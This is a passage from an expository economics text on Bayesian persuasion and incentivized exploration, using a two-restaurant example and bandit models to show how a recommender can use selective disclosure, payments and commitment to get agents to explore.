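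The best investigation is the one whose line is highest at the prior. Plotting the greatest height for every possible prior gives the *concave envelope*, which looks like a string stretched tightly over the top of the graph. In the example, the envelope rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the belief goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays at 1. At the prior of 0.3, its height is 0.6.

Persuasion helps the principal if and only if the envelope lies above the graph at the prior. If the graph is concave everywhere, it is its own envelope, so the principal does best to reveal nothing. If the graph is convex, the principal does best to reveal everything.

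In *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, Kamenica (2019) traces the method to the game theorists Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler. In the 1960s they were advising the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which worried that American negotiating tactics might reveal something about the country's arsenal. The method can be graphed only for two or three states, because more states would need too many dimensions.

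### The second diner

Let b be the second diner's belief that the old restaurant is worth 0.8. The old restaurant's posterior mean is 0.2 + 0.6b, which is at most 0.5 when b is at most 0.5. If the guide counts a trial of the new restaurant as 1 and anything else as 0, its payoff is 1 up to b = 0.5 and 0 beyond. The concave envelope of this payoff stays at 1 up to b = 0.5, then falls in a straight line to 0 at b = 1. At the prior, b = 0.6, its height is 0.8.

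Slivkins derives a general formula for an old restaurant with two possible values, v_H and v_L, and prior means m₁ for the old restaurant and m₂ for the new one. Let q be the probability of a message that sends the diner to the new restaurant. Let x be the old restaurant's posterior mean after that message, and y its posterior mean after any other. These means average to m₁, so

qx + (1 − q)y = m₁, which gives q = (y − m₁)/(y − x).

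Raising either x or y raises q. But the diner goes to the new restaurant only if x is at most m₂, and y can't be more than v_H. The guide therefore sets both to their limits:

q = (v_H − m₁)/(v_H − m₂) = (0.8 − 0.56)/(0.8 − 0.5) = 0.8.

Full disclosure would make x equal to v_L, which is 0.2. The denominator would then be 0.6 and q would be only 0.4.

To achieve 0.8, the guide always recommends the new restaurant when the old one is bad, and recommends it two-thirds of the time when the old one is good. The table shows the average outcomes for 100 such towns.

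| Old restaurant | Guide recommends the new one | Guide recommends the old one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 20 |

A diner who gets a recommendation for the new restaurant knows that the old one is equally likely to be good or bad. The old one's posterior mean is therefore 0.5, the same as the new one's, so the diner is willing to try the new one. A diner who gets a recommendation for the old restaurant knows that it is worth 0.8 and goes there.

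### What makes the recommendation work

On average, a recommendation is good news about the new restaurant, and the guide uses this to get diners to explore. In 40 of the 100 towns the old restaurant is bad, and a diner who follows the advice gains 0.3 in expectation, for a total of 12 across those towns. In another 40 the old restaurant is good and the diner loses 0.3 in expectation, also for a total of 12. Kremer and colleagues write the condition for following a recommendation as a requirement that the expected gain be at least as large as the expected loss. Here the guide has added cases where the diner loses until the two are equal.

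With full disclosure, the diner would get 0.68 on average. Under the guide's rule, the diner gets 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.56, the same as with no information. The guide has used the whole difference of 0.12 to get an average of 0.4 extra trials, each of which lowers the diner's expected payoff by 0.3.

Sellers can use the same method. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that a car dealer might tell some customers that a car isn't for them, because this makes the dealer more believable to the rest. The dealer does best when the remaining customers are just confident enough to buy.

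The old restaurant's low value, v_L, doesn't appear in the formula for q. Suppose a bad old restaurant were worth 0 instead of 0.2 and the probability of a good one were 0.7, which keeps the prior mean at 0.56. The old restaurant would then be bad in fewer towns, 30 out of 100, but the diner would gain 0.5 in each of them. The total gain of 15 would offset a loss of 0.3 in each of 50 more trials, so the guide would again reach 80 trials.

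The old restaurant's low value still has to be below 0.5, the new restaurant's prior mean. If even a bad meal at the old restaurant were worth 0.55, nothing the guide learned there could make the new one look better than the old one, and the second diner would ignore any recommendation to try it.

If the first arm can take many values, the principal should have the agent explore when the agent gives up least by doing so, which is when the first arm is only a little better than the second arm's prior mean. In an example from Kremer and colleagues, the first arm's value is uniformly distributed between −1 and 5, and the second's between −5 and 5, so the second has a prior mean of 0. Under full disclosure, the second agent tries the second arm only if the first is worth less than 0, which happens with probability 1/6. If the principal instead recommends the second arm whenever the first is worth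 at most 1, the first arm's posterior mean after that recommendation is 0, the same as the second's prior mean, so the agent is willing to follow. This doubles the probability of a trial to 1/3, and the principal doesn't need to randomize.

### Why recommendations are enough

The guide wouldn't get any more trials by sending something more elaborate than a recommendation, such as a star rating or a selection of reviews. This follows from a version of the *revelation principle*, whose proof turns any rule for sending messages into one that sends only recommendations.

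1. For each message the rule can produce, work out which restaurant the diner would choose after reading it.
2. Replace the message with a recommendation of that restaurant.
3. A diner who gets a recommendation for the new restaurant now knows only that the original message was one of those that would have led there. After each of these messages, the new restaurant's posterior mean was at least as high as the old one's.
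4. The difference between the two means, given only the recommendation, is a weighted average of the differences after the original messages. None of those was negative, so the average isn't either, and the diner follows the recommendation.

The diner always ends up at the same restaurant as under the original rule. The guide can therefore limit itself to *incentive-compatible* recommendations, meaning those that a diner who knows the rule does best to follow.

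Merging messages can also increase exploration, because a separate message may give some diners more reason to explore than they need. Suppose the old restaurant has a mean reward of 0.8 if it is good and 0.2 if it is bad, and the new one has an expected reward of 0.5. Out of 100 towns, the guide announces "the old restaurant is bad" in 10, "reviews are mixed" in 60 where the old restaurant is equally likely to be good or bad, and "the old restaurant is good" in 30. Diners try the new restaurant after either of the first two announcements, so 70 towns explore. If the guide instead just recommends the new restaurant in all 70, the old one's posterior mean there is 0.46. Because this is below 0.5, the guide can also recommend the new restaurant in 10 towns where the old one is good, which raises the posterior mean to 0.5 and the number of towns that explore to 80.

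The guide needs to check only that the agent will follow a recommendation for the new restaurant. Kremer and colleagues point out that if agents follow the recommendation for the arm with the lower prior mean, they will follow the other one too. Here the old restaurant leads by 0.06 in expected reward before any message. The two are tied after a recommendation for the new restaurant, which comes with probability 0.8. The lead must still average 0.06, so the old restaurant must lead by 0.3 when the guide recommends it.

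The principle can fail when several receivers' choices affect one another and the principal can't count on them to settle on the outcome it prefers. Recommendations may then not be enough. This problem doesn't arise in the town, because each diner's reward depends only on the restaurant they choose.

### When the diner is indifferent

If the guide recommends the new restaurant exactly two times in three when the old one is good, a diner who gets that recommendation is indifferent between the two. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an indifferent receiver does what the sender wants, but Slivkins assumes that ties go to the arm with the higher prior mean, here the old restaurant. Under Slivkins's rule, the guide can bring the overall probability of a trial as close to 0.8 as it likes but never reach it. For example, if it recommends the new restaurant 65 percent of the time when the old one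 is good, a recommendation lowers the old one's posterior mean to 0.496. The diner then strictly prefers the new restaurant, and the overall probability of a trial is 0.79.

A principal can usually break ties this way with negligible loss. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2024) prove in *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* that, with finitely many states and actions, the sender's payoff doesn't depend on how the receiver breaks ties if each action the receiver might choose is strictly better than all the others at some belief. Both restaurants meet this condition.

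In their counterexample, a judge can convict with either of two sentences, life in prison or death, and considers them equally just. The prosecutor values a life sentence at 1, an acquittal at 0 and a death sentence at −1. The prior probability of guilt is 0.25, so the best investigation leads to conviction half the time. That investigation is worth 0.5 to the prosecutor if the judge always chooses life and −0.5 if the judge always chooses death. No investigation could make the judge strictly prefer life to death, so a prosecutor who expects the judge to choose death does better not to investigate.

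### Persuasion without lying

In 40 of the 100 towns, the guide sends the diner to a restaurant that it expects to be worse, and the diner knows how often this happens. Kamenica describes such a receiver's beliefs as well calibrated, because when the receiver thinks a state has a given probability, the state occurs in that share of cases. Diners who are sent to the new restaurant believe there is a 50% chance that the old one is bad, and it is bad in half of their towns.

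A guide would be lying if it published one rule and followed another. Suppose it promised to recommend the new restaurant only when the old one was bad, but recommended it to everybody. Diners who believed the promise would all go and get 0.5 on average, less than the 0.56 they would get by ignoring the guide. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that if persuasion systematically harms the people it targets, those people are probably not fully rational.

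### Why the guide has to commit

Economists call communication *cheap talk* when the sender learns the state first and can then say anything without penalty. Suppose the guide has just learned that the old restaurant is good. Its rule requires it to recommend the old restaurant one time in three, but a patient guide would rather have the diner try the new one, so it always recommends that. A diner who expects this learns nothing from the recommendation and goes to the old restaurant. The probability of a trial falls from 0.8 to 0, below the 0.4 from publishing the report. Similarly, Kamenica and Lin (2024) point out in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* that without commitment, the judge in the courtroom example ignores the prosecutor and always acquits.

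An impatient guide, with a discount factor below 0.75, doesn't want anyone to try the new restaurant when the old one is worth 0.8. Its interests match the diner's in both states, so it has no reason to mislead, and the diner can believe what it says.

Cheap talk can also work between parties who disagree. *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) studies senders who want the same thing in every state. Without commitment, such a sender must get the same payoff from every message it uses, since otherwise it would send only the best one. On the graph, it can therefore join points only with flat lines. The guide's graph is at 1 on one side of the prior and 0 on the other, so no flat line can help the guide.

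In one of their examples, exactly one of two reforms is good, and each is equally likely to be the good one. A lawmaker will pass a reform only if at least 75% sure that it is the good one. A think tank gets a payoff of 2 if reform 2 passes, 1 if reform 1 passes, and 0 if neither does. If the think tank says nothing, the lawmaker passes neither, and the think tank gets 0.

With cheap talk, the think tank can get an expected payoff of 1. It always recommends reform 2 when that reform is good, and a third of the time when it isn't. After that recommendation, the lawmaker is exactly three-quarters sure that reform 2 is good and passes it half the time, which is worth 1 to the think tank. Recommending reform 1 is also worth 1, because the lawmaker always follows that advice, so the think tank has no reason to misreport. If it could commit to the same recommendations and the lawmaker always followed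 them, its expected payoff would be 5/3.

Kamenica and Lin showed that, for almost all preferences with finitely many states and actions, the sender gains from commitment if and only if its best rule has to involve chance, as the guide's "two times in three" does. One direction of this result says that commitment adds nothing if some best rule sends a fixed message in each state. Suppose that under such a rule, there were a state in which the sender would rather have the action that another message leads to. The sender could then improve the rule by occasionally sending that other message in that state, too rarely to change how the receiver responds. Since a best rule can't be improved, there is no such state, and the sender has no reason to break the rule even without a commitment.

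The test applies only when the number of states is finite. In Kremer and colleagues' example with continuous values, the best rule is a cutoff with no coin toss, yet a principal who always wanted a trial would ignore the cutoff if allowed to.

Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that commitment is often realistic because laws require disclosure, organizations publish their procedures or have reputations to protect, and outsiders can often check results. A later section covers whether this holds for recommendation platforms.

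### Comparing information with money

Kamenica and Gentzkow distinguish two ways to get a person to do something: changing what the person gains from it and changing what the person believes. A payment does the first. The guide's recommendation does the second, because it leaves both meals unchanged and only keeps the diner from learning for certain whether the old restaurant is good. This costs the guide nothing, but it can't raise the probability of a trial above 0.8.

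The guide can secure a trial in the remaining 20 towns out of 100 by paying. If it publishes the first diner's report, it has to pay 0.3 whenever the old restaurant is good, so a certain trial costs 0.18 on average. If it says nothing, the second diner will accept 0.06, the same payment as on the first evening. The guide could also use its recommendation rule and pay 0.3 only in the remaining 20 towns, which again costs 0.06 on average. Either way it saves 0.12 compared with publishing, which is what the report would have been worth to the second diner on average.

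## Persuading a sequence of agents

After the guide's recommendation to the second diner, there are still 20 towns out of 100 where nobody has tried the new restaurant. The old one is worth 0.8 in all 20. The guide is in a stronger position when a third diner arrives, because it now knows what the new restaurant is worth in the other 80 towns.

Suppose the guide recommends the new restaurant to the third diner if the second diner found it to be worth 1, and also if the second diner never went there. The third diner can't tell these situations apart. In 40 towns, the new restaurant has proved to be worth 1. The old one is bad in 20 of these, where the third diner gains 0.8 by following the advice, and good in the other 20, where the gain is 0.2, for a total gain of 20. In the 20 towns where the third diner would be the first to go, the expected loss is 0.3 each, or 6 in total. The gain exceeds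 the loss, so the third diner goes. From the fourth diner on, the guide knows both values in every town and sends everybody to the better restaurant, without paying anyone.

### The planner's problem

Kremer and colleagues solved this problem for a line of any length. Two arms have rewards R₁ and R₂, which are the same for every agent. Nobody knows the rewards at the start, and their priors are independent and spread continuously over a range. The prior means are m₁ and m₂, with m₁ > m₂. Agents arrive one at a time. Each knows their place in line and the planner's rule, but sees nobody else's choices or rewards. The planner sees every choice and reward, commits to the rule in advance, and wants to maximize the average reward across the whole line.

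The first agent takes arm 1, since the planner has no information to offer yet. After that, by the revelation principle, the planner only needs to recommend an arm to each agent. Once agents have tried both arms, the planner should always recommend the better one, which gives agents the highest reward and makes its advice more believable.

So the planner's only remaining decision is which agent will be the first to try arm 2 for each possible value of R₁. Let I_t be the set of values for which agent t is the first. A policy divides the possible values of R₁ among the agents, and may leave some for which nobody ever explores.

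### The balance each agent faces

An agent who gets a recommendation for arm 2 may be in either of two situations.

- An earlier agent has tried arm 2, and it is better. The agent gains R₂ − R₁ by following the advice.
- R₁ belongs to the agent's own set I_t, so nobody has tried arm 2 yet. The agent loses R₁ − m₂ on average.

The agent follows the advice if the gain, weighted by its probability, is at least as large as the loss:

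E[R₂ − R₁, counted only if R₁ is in an earlier agent's set and R₂ > R₁] ≥ E[R₁ − m₂, counted only if R₁ is in I_t].

The left side doesn't depend on I_t, so each agent arrives with a fixed allowance of expected loss that the planner can use up. Nobody has tried arm 2 before agent 2 arrives, so this agent has no allowance and the planner can only persuade them as in the previous section. Agent 3's allowance comes from what agent 2 learned, agent 4's from what agents 2 and 3 learned, and so on.

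### Why the best policy is a sequence of thresholds

In the best policy, agent 2 explores for all values of R₁ up to some threshold i₂, agent 3 explores for values between i₂ and a higher threshold i₃, and so on for later agents. Low values are assigned to earlier agents because when R₁ is low, an agent gives up less by exploring and later agents gain more from it.

Kremer and colleagues prove this by exchanging values of R₁ between agents. Suppose m₂ is 0, and an early agent explores when R₁ is near 4 while a later one explores when it is near 1. A trial near 4 uses up about four times as much allowance as a trial near 1. The planner can therefore move some of the values near 4 from the early agent to the later one, and give the early agent values near 1 that are four times as likely, without changing the early agent's expected loss. Agents between these two benefit because the planner has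 learned about arm 2 in four times as many cases, and in each one arm 2 is more likely to be the better arm. The later agent benefits for the same reason. Any policy that isn't a sequence of thresholds allows an exchange like this, so no such policy can be the best.

The constraint binds for every agent except the last one to explore, meaning that the gain exactly equals the loss. If agent 3's constraint did not bind while agent 4 still had to explore for some values, the planner could have agent 3 explore for a few of those values instead. In those cases, agents 3 and 4 would on average get m₂ and then the better of the two arms, rather than R₁ and then m₂. Their total would be higher, and nobody after them would be affected.

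A binding constraint also means that the agent gets no benefit from the planner's information. The gains from good advice cancel the losses from exploring, so the agent gets m₁ on average, the same as from taking arm 1 without advice.

### The worked example

In the previous section's example, R₁ is uniform between −1 and 5 and R₂ is uniform between −5 and 5, so m₁ = 2 and m₂ = 0. Agent 2's threshold is 1. We can find the other thresholds from the constraint in three steps.

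1. If R₁ = r, arm 2 is better with probability (5 − r)/10, and then by (5 − r)/2 on average. Knowing R₂ is therefore worth (5 − r)²/20 to a later agent.
2. If earlier agents have explored for every value up to i, averaging this over R₁ gives the next agent an allowance of (216 − (5 − i)³)/360.
3. If the next agent explores for values between i and j, the expected loss is (j² − i²)/12.

Setting the loss equal to the allowance gives

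j² = i² + (216 − (5 − i)³)/30.

Starting from i = 1, this gives j² = 1 + 152/30 = 6.07, so agent 3's threshold is 2.46. The formula then gives 3.57 for agent 4 and 4.45 for agent 5. For agent 6 it gives 5.20, which is above the highest possible value, so agent 6 explores for all remaining values.

| Agent | Explores for R₁ up to | Probability of being the first to try arm 2 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
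| 2 | 1.00 | 33.3% | 2.00 |
| 3 | 2.46 | 24.4% | 2.00 |
| 4 | 3.57 | 18.4% | 2.00 |
| 5 | 4.45 | 14.8% | 2.00 |
| 6 | 5.00 | 9.1% | 2.17 |
| 7 and later | – | 0% | 2.60 |

Kremer and colleagues' published appendix gives 3.23 for agent 3, and their text has agent 4 finishing the exploration. The appendix correctly finds that when R₁ is at most 1 and arm 2 is better, arm 2 is better by 38/15 on average. But it then multiplies this gain by the probability that R₁ is at most 1, and leaves out the one-half chance that arm 2 is in fact better. If agent 3's range extends by x beyond 1, the correct equation is

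½ × 2/(2 + x) × 38/15 = x/2,

which gives x = 1.46. (Without the ½, the equation gives x = 2.34 rather than the printed 2.23, so there is a small arithmetical slip too.) Bimpikis and Papanastasiou repeat the figure of 3.23 in their survey. An agent 3 who did the sums would refuse to follow a policy with that threshold, because after a recommendation for arm 2, that arm would still look worse than arm 1 by about 0.68.

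### Why only a few agents explore

The number of explorers stays the same however long the line is. The losses of everyone from agent 3 onwards add up to at most m₁ − m₂, which is 2 here. Each of these agents with a binding constraint bears a loss at least as large as agent 3's allowance, which is 0.42, because allowances only grow as the planner learns more. So at most 2/0.42 = 4.7 agents after the second can have a binding constraint. Here there are three. (Kremer and colleagues state this bound for the position in line at which exploration ends, which is slightly too strong, since that position is 6 in their own example.)

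The total loss from having to persuade agents is therefore a fixed amount, so the average loss per agent shrinks in proportion to 1/T. In the example, a planner who could make agent 2 try arm 2 immediately would collect only 0.23 more in total, even with infinitely many agents. Publishing every result would leave each agent from the third onwards 0.35 worse off than if they knew both arms.

If the line is short, some exploration isn't worthwhile even for the planner. With T agents in total, a trial by agent t is worth its cost only if R₁ is below the value v that solves

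(T − t) × E[R₂ − v, counted only if R₂ > v] = v − m₂.

With 100 agents in the example, this limit is about 4.07 for agent 5. The first three explorers keep the thresholds in the table, and agent 5 explores for values between 3.57 and 4.07. The value is above 4.07 15 percent of the time, and then nobody explores. The limit falls as t rises, because fewer agents are left to benefit, although the paper's text describes it as rising.

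### Agents who don't know their place in line

Drivers using a navigation app may know whether it is before or after rush hour, but probably not how many people have already asked about a particular road. This uncertainty about their place in line makes them easier to persuade. In the extreme case, an agent is equally likely to be anywhere in the line, so their expected reward is the average over the whole line. The planner wants to maximize that same average, so the agent follows any policy the planner would choose with full control.

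A little uncertainty about the order of arrival is often enough to persuade diners to explore. Suppose the second and third diners can't tell which of them came first. The guide sends the second diner to the new restaurant in every town and the third to whichever is better. Over 100 towns, the second diner loses 6 by following a recommendation for the new restaurant. The third gains 22, because the new restaurant is worth 1 in 50 towns and the old one averages 0.56. Each diner is equally likely to be second or third, so the possible gain outweighs the possible loss and both follow the recommendation. The second diner completes the exploration, one evening sooner than before.

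For the general case, Kremer and colleagues divide the line of agents into blocks and assume that agents know only which block they are in. The best policy still uses thresholds, but only the first agent in each block ever explores. The other agents' gains count towards the same average, so they can offset the first agent's expected loss from exploring. In the uniform example, if agents 2 to 6 didn't know their order, the planner could have agent 2 try arm 2 whatever R₁ was, because agent 2's expected loss of 2 is smaller than the other four agents' combined gain of 2.4. Merging neighbouring blocks always brings the result closer to what a planner with full control would achieve.

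The policy gives agents a reason to find out their place in the sequence, though. A diner who learned that they were second would refuse to explore, since 0.5 is less than 0.56. Kremer and colleagues point out that agents might waste effort on finding out, and that a planner worried about this may prefer the policy for agents who know their exact place.

*Prior-Agnostic Incentive-Compatible Exploration* (Ramalingam, Bastani and Roth, 2026) drops the assumption that the planner and all agents share one prior, relying instead on agents' uncertainty about their place in line. Its algorithms have low swap regret, meaning that replacing one recommended arm with another every time it was recommended would gain little. An agent who could have arrived in any of the rounds where a given arm was recommended therefore does nearly as well by following the recommendation as by choosing another arm. This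 is true whatever the agent believes about the rewards, and the planner doesn't need to know those beliefs.

Agents can know roughly where they are in line. With T agents in total, it is enough for each to be unsure of their place over a stretch somewhat longer than the square root of T, which is about a thousand places in a line of a million. Agents must also believe that every arm has a real chance of being the best and that rewards change only slowly. The planner's guarantee is then only approximate, since some agents could gain a little by disobeying.

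### A new product and a crowd of consumers

Kremer and colleagues assume that one trial reveals everything, but a platform usually needs many people to try a film or song before it can tell whether the product is good. *Recommender Systems as Mechanisms for Social Learning* (Che and Hörner, 2017) studies a platform that has just released such a product. Consumers arrive in a steady flow, and each decides once whether to try it, at a cost c in time or money. The product is worth 1 if it is good and 0 if it is bad. The prior probability that it is good, p₀, is below c, so nobody would try it unprompted.

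The platform learns only through breakthroughs, which are conclusive good news that arrives at rate λ(ρ + α) if the product is good and never if it is bad. Here α is the share of consumers trying the product, and ρ stands for *background learning* from sources such as the platform's own research or fans who need no persuading. As time passes without news, the platform's probability p that the product is good falls below p₀.

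Once good news arrives, the platform should recommend the product to everybody. The question is how many people should get a recommendation before that. Che and Hörner call such recommendations *spam*. A consumer who gets one can't tell whether it is spam, and makes the same comparison as the third diner. Let g be the probability that news has arrived by now. A consumer gains 1 − c if it has, and loses c − p on average if it hasn't. The largest share the platform can spam satisfies

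g × (1 − c) = (1 − g) × α × (c − p).

The beliefs must average to the prior, so g + (1 − g)p = p₀. Substituting this gives

α = (1 − c)(p₀ − p) / [(1 − p₀)(c − p)].

On the day of release, p equals p₀ and α is zero, because everybody knows that no news can have arrived yet. As time passes, consumers think it increasingly likely that the platform has learned something good, so the platform can spam a growing share of them even though its own opinion of the product is getting worse. It stops spamming when p reaches the point where another trial is no longer worth its cost.

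In one of Che and Hörner's numerical examples, c is 2/3, p₀ is 1/2, λ is 0.8, ρ is 0.25 and the platform discounts the future at a rate of 0.1. Under the formula, the spammed share can rise from 0 to 31 percent, and exploration stops when p has fallen to 0.35. A platform in full control would have everybody try the product from the start and would reach the same belief in 0.61 units of time. A platform that has to persuade takes 1.80, about three times as long. This delay doesn't become negligible as the line gets longer, because the platform is limited by the time learning takes and not by the number of people it can ask.

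Background learning serves the same purpose as the first diner's visit. If ρ is 0, no good news can arrive before someone explores, so consumers know that any early recommendation is spam, and nobody ever tries the product. Che and Hörner suggest that this is one reason for a platform to pay for its own research. The music service Pandora, for example, hires musicologists to classify songs by some 450 attributes. Such research replaces some of the consumers' trials and makes the platform's recommendations more believable, which speeds up the remaining trials.

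Public ratings are less effective than private recommendations. If a rating went up on a predictable date, everyone would know it was spam, because good news almost never arrives at exactly that moment. The platform therefore has to start its spam campaign at a random time. In the same numerical example, a platform that never receives news launches a campaign only 31 percent of the time.

Uncertainty about timing helps here as well. If consumers don't know how long ago the product came out, and it stays relevant for long enough, they think they have probably arrived after testing has ended, when any recommendation is genuine. The platform can then do as well as with full control.

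Persuading people to explore is much harder when they can wait. In *Optimal Design for Social Learning* (2015), an earlier version of the paper, Che and Hörner let people put off their decision. Take a film that is good with probability 0.6 and costs viewers 2/3, and a platform whose own research identifies a good film a quarter of the time. If viewers can't wait, their formulas let the platform spam 43 percent of the first viewers. If those viewers can come back one period later with a discount factor of 0.9, the share drops to 2 percent, because waiting lets them use other people's experience. In the full model, the best policy is to reveal nothing at first, so that early arrivals have no reason to act yet. The platform then sends a burst of spam that tapers off.

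### Where a payment helps most

Keeping results secret cuts the payment needed to make the second diner's trial certain from 0.18 to 0.06. But with secrecy alone, the third diner carries out any remaining trials without payment, so paying the 0.06 achieves very little. It brings the trial forward by one evening in a fifth of towns. At γ = 0.9, the diners' total discounted reward is 7.32 with secrecy alone and 7.33 if the guide also pays the second diner.

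Kremer and colleagues remark that a planner with some cash should spend it all on the second agent and leave the rest of the policy unchanged, and that a planner with a large budget could use it on the second "or even the first agent". The uniform example supports spending on the second agent rather than later ones, because early information helps persuade everyone who comes later. If the planner spends 1 in expectation on agent 2, that agent's threshold rises from 1 to 3.61, every later agent has a larger allowance, and agent 4 finishes the exploration. The total loss from delay falls from 0.23 to 0.01. If the planner spends the same amount on agent 3, agent 4 again finishes, but the loss falls only to 0.18, because agent 2 explores no more than before.

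In the two-restaurant town, the same reasoning favours the first agent even more, since paying the first diner 0.06 achieves OPT. A guide with a budget of only 0.03 could pay the first diner 0.06 with probability 1/2, which would add 0.10 to the total reward. Spending the 0.03 on the second diner instead would add about 0.005. Paying the first diner is better because if the meal at the new restaurant is worth 1, nobody then needs to visit the old one.

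In the uniform example, agent 2 is the better choice for trying arm 2. With 100 agents, paying agent 1 to start with arm 2 costs 2. Having agent 2 try it whenever the planner wants costs 1.31, partly because the planner has seen R₁ by then and can skip the trial if R₁ is high. The total reward is also slightly higher. So the remark holds when arm 1 is likely to make the second trial unnecessary, but not in general.

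In the uniform example, payments also add little to secrecy when the sequence of agents is long. A budget of 1, spent optimally, raises the agents' total reward by only 0.22. A planner who weighs payments and rewards equally wouldn't spend that much, but might spend a much smaller amount.

### Who bears the cost

Paying and persuading both get diners to explore, but they place the burden on different people. The table gives each diner's expected payoff in the two-restaurant town, including any payment, and the total discounted reward from meals at γ = 0.9.

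| Policy | Diner 1 | Diner 2 | Diner 3 | Each later diner | Expected payment | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0 | 7.00 |
| Publish, and pay diner 2 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 7.33 |
| Keep results secret, and pay diner 2 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.06 | 7.33 |
| Keep results secret, and pay nobody | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0 | 7.32 |
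| Pay diner 1 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.06 | 7.52 |

When the guide publishes everything and pays, nobody is worse off than with publishing alone, and the guide bears the whole cost. With secrecy alone, the second diner loses 0.12 and the third loses 0.02 compared with publishing, while each later diner gains 0.06. The town as a whole gains once three more people have eaten.

In the uniform example, secrecy makes more agents worse off, and by more. If the planner published everything, agent 2 would get 2.08 and each agent after that 2.25. Under the threshold policy, agents 2 to 5 get 2 and agent 6 gets 2.17, so all five are worse off, by 0.93 in total. Each agent after the sixth gains 0.35, so three of them make up for the loss. *Do you trust recommendations?* (2018), an interview with Hörner by the Toulouse School of Economics, describes the aim as systems that are better for everyone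 collectively "even when they put more strain on ...".

Whether this is fair depends on who the early agents are. A person who uses a platform for many products will be early for some and late for others, and probably gains overall. Somebody who is always among the first to see new films keeps giving up some benefit so that others get information. Even so, secrecy never makes an agent worse off than having no information, because they could ignore the advice.

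Money also has practical drawbacks that the models leave out. Che and Hörner note that platforms rarely pay people to watch films or listen to songs, because they can't easily check whether someone paid attention. Payments may attract an unrepresentative group of reviewers. They found limited exceptions, such as Amazon's programme of free products for selected reviewers and a restaurant-booking site that gave discounts to diners who wrote reviews.

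### Research on combining the two

Bimpikis and Papanastasiou describe combining messages and payments over a sequence of customers as an interesting direction for future work. Economists have made more progress with a single agent. *Persuasion and Incentives Through the Lens of Duality* (2019) adds payments to the Bayesian persuasion model, as Li had done independently in 2017.

Luo (2025), in *Paying and Persuading*, gives an example where combining payment and persuasion is better than using either alone. A manager wants an employee to work on project 1, which is worth 2.5 to the manager. The employee gets 1 from project 1 if it suits them and −2 if it doesn't. For project 0 these payoffs are reversed, so the employee gets −2 if project 1 suits them and 1 if it doesn't. The employee can also refuse both projects and get 0. The prior probability that project 1 suits the employee is 1/6,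 and only the manager can find out whether it does.

- With information alone, the manager tells the employee about a bad fit often enough that silence raises the probability of a good fit to 2/3. The employee then chooses project 1, which happens a quarter of the time, and the manager gets 0.625.
- With money alone, the manager says nothing and pays 2, which leaves 0.5. (Luo describes this as the case where the manager discloses everything, but full disclosure would leave only about 0.42, because the employee would then want 3 to accept a bad fit.)
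- With both, the manager's silence raises the probability only to 1/3, but it happens half the time. The manager then offers a payment of 1 and keeps 1.5, for an average of 0.75.

Information reduces the payment needed to get the employee to agree, and paying the employee lets the manager stay silent more often. Secrecy likewise reduces the payment needed to get the second diner to experiment.

Luo finds that if the same employee returns for a second period, the manager should pay in the first period only after promising full information in the second, because until then, promising better information costs less than paying cash. A guide whose diners eat out only once can't do this, since they have no use for better advice later.

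Payments may also help with the commitment problem. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) studies players who can commit to payments but not to what they will say. It constructs payments that achieve what the sender could achieve by committing to a disclosure rule. This could help a guide that can sign an enforceable contract but can't prove it follows its own recommendation rule.

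With many agents, a small amount of money at the start may be enough. *Incentivizing Exploration with Linear Contexts and Combinatorial Actions* (2023) studies agents whose choices can combine several components, and finds that they follow a standard bandit algorithm's recommendations after a fixed amount of initial exploration. If the principal pays for that initial stage, the total payment does not grow with the number of agents who arrive later. This result is similar to Kremer and colleagues' advice to spend early, but it also covers rewards that vary at random.

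Secrecy and money together can still be insufficient when the agents hold the information themselves. In *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning* (Brandl, Huang and Jain, 2026), one of two actions is correct and each agent has a private hint about which. The planner sees only the agents' choices, decides what to tell each agent about earlier ones, and can subsidize either action. Its goal is to keep the expected number of wrong choices finite over an infinite sequence of agents.

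Brandl and colleagues prove that for a broad class of hints, no combination of disclosure and subsidies with a finite budget can achieve this unless the agents would do so by themselves. Accurate advice makes agents ignore their own hints, so their choices reveal nothing new. Vague advice keeps their choices informative but leads to more mistakes.

The budget in this result is the total the planner must be ready to pay, and it has to be unlimited even though the planner can make its actual spending as small as it likes. The planner subsidizes the action that looks wrong, and an agent who declines the subsidy reveals a hint in favour of the popular action. As evidence for the popular action builds up, the subsidy has to grow to keep agents' choices informative, but fewer and fewer agents accept it.

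## Noisy rewards, hidden exploration and its price

In the two-restaurant town, one meal reveals a restaurant's exact value, so the guide needs only one trial of each. Suppose instead that every meal is either good, worth 1, or bad, worth 0, and that the restaurants differ in how often they serve good meals. The old restaurant's meals are good 80 percent of the time with probability 0.6, and 20 percent of the time with probability 0.4. The new restaurant's meals are good either 90 or 10 percent of the time, with equal probability. The prior means are still 0.56 and 0.5.

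When rewards are noisy, one trial no longer reveals whether the new restaurant is the better kind. Even if it is, its first meal is bad one time in ten. A bad first meal lowers its posterior mean to 0.18, and diners who saw that result would never go back. The guide therefore has to send people there repeatedly, including some right after a bad report. The thresholds that Kremer and colleagues found for fixed rewards don't cover this, because their planner stops exploring after a single trial.

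### Hiding exploration among good advice

In *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration*, Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis (2015) hide a few exploratory recommendations among many that are best for the agent. Slivkins presents a simple version of the method.

1. Recommend arm 1, which has the higher prior mean, to the first N₀ agents.
2. For each later agent, toss a biased coin. With probability ε, explore: ask a bandit algorithm which arm it would choose next, recommend that arm, and feed the result back to the algorithm.
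3. Otherwise, exploit: recommend the arm with the highest posterior mean, given the first N₀ results and the results of all earlier exploration rounds.

Any bandit algorithm works, even one that always chooses arm 2. Agents know these rules and their place in line, but not the result of the coin flip.

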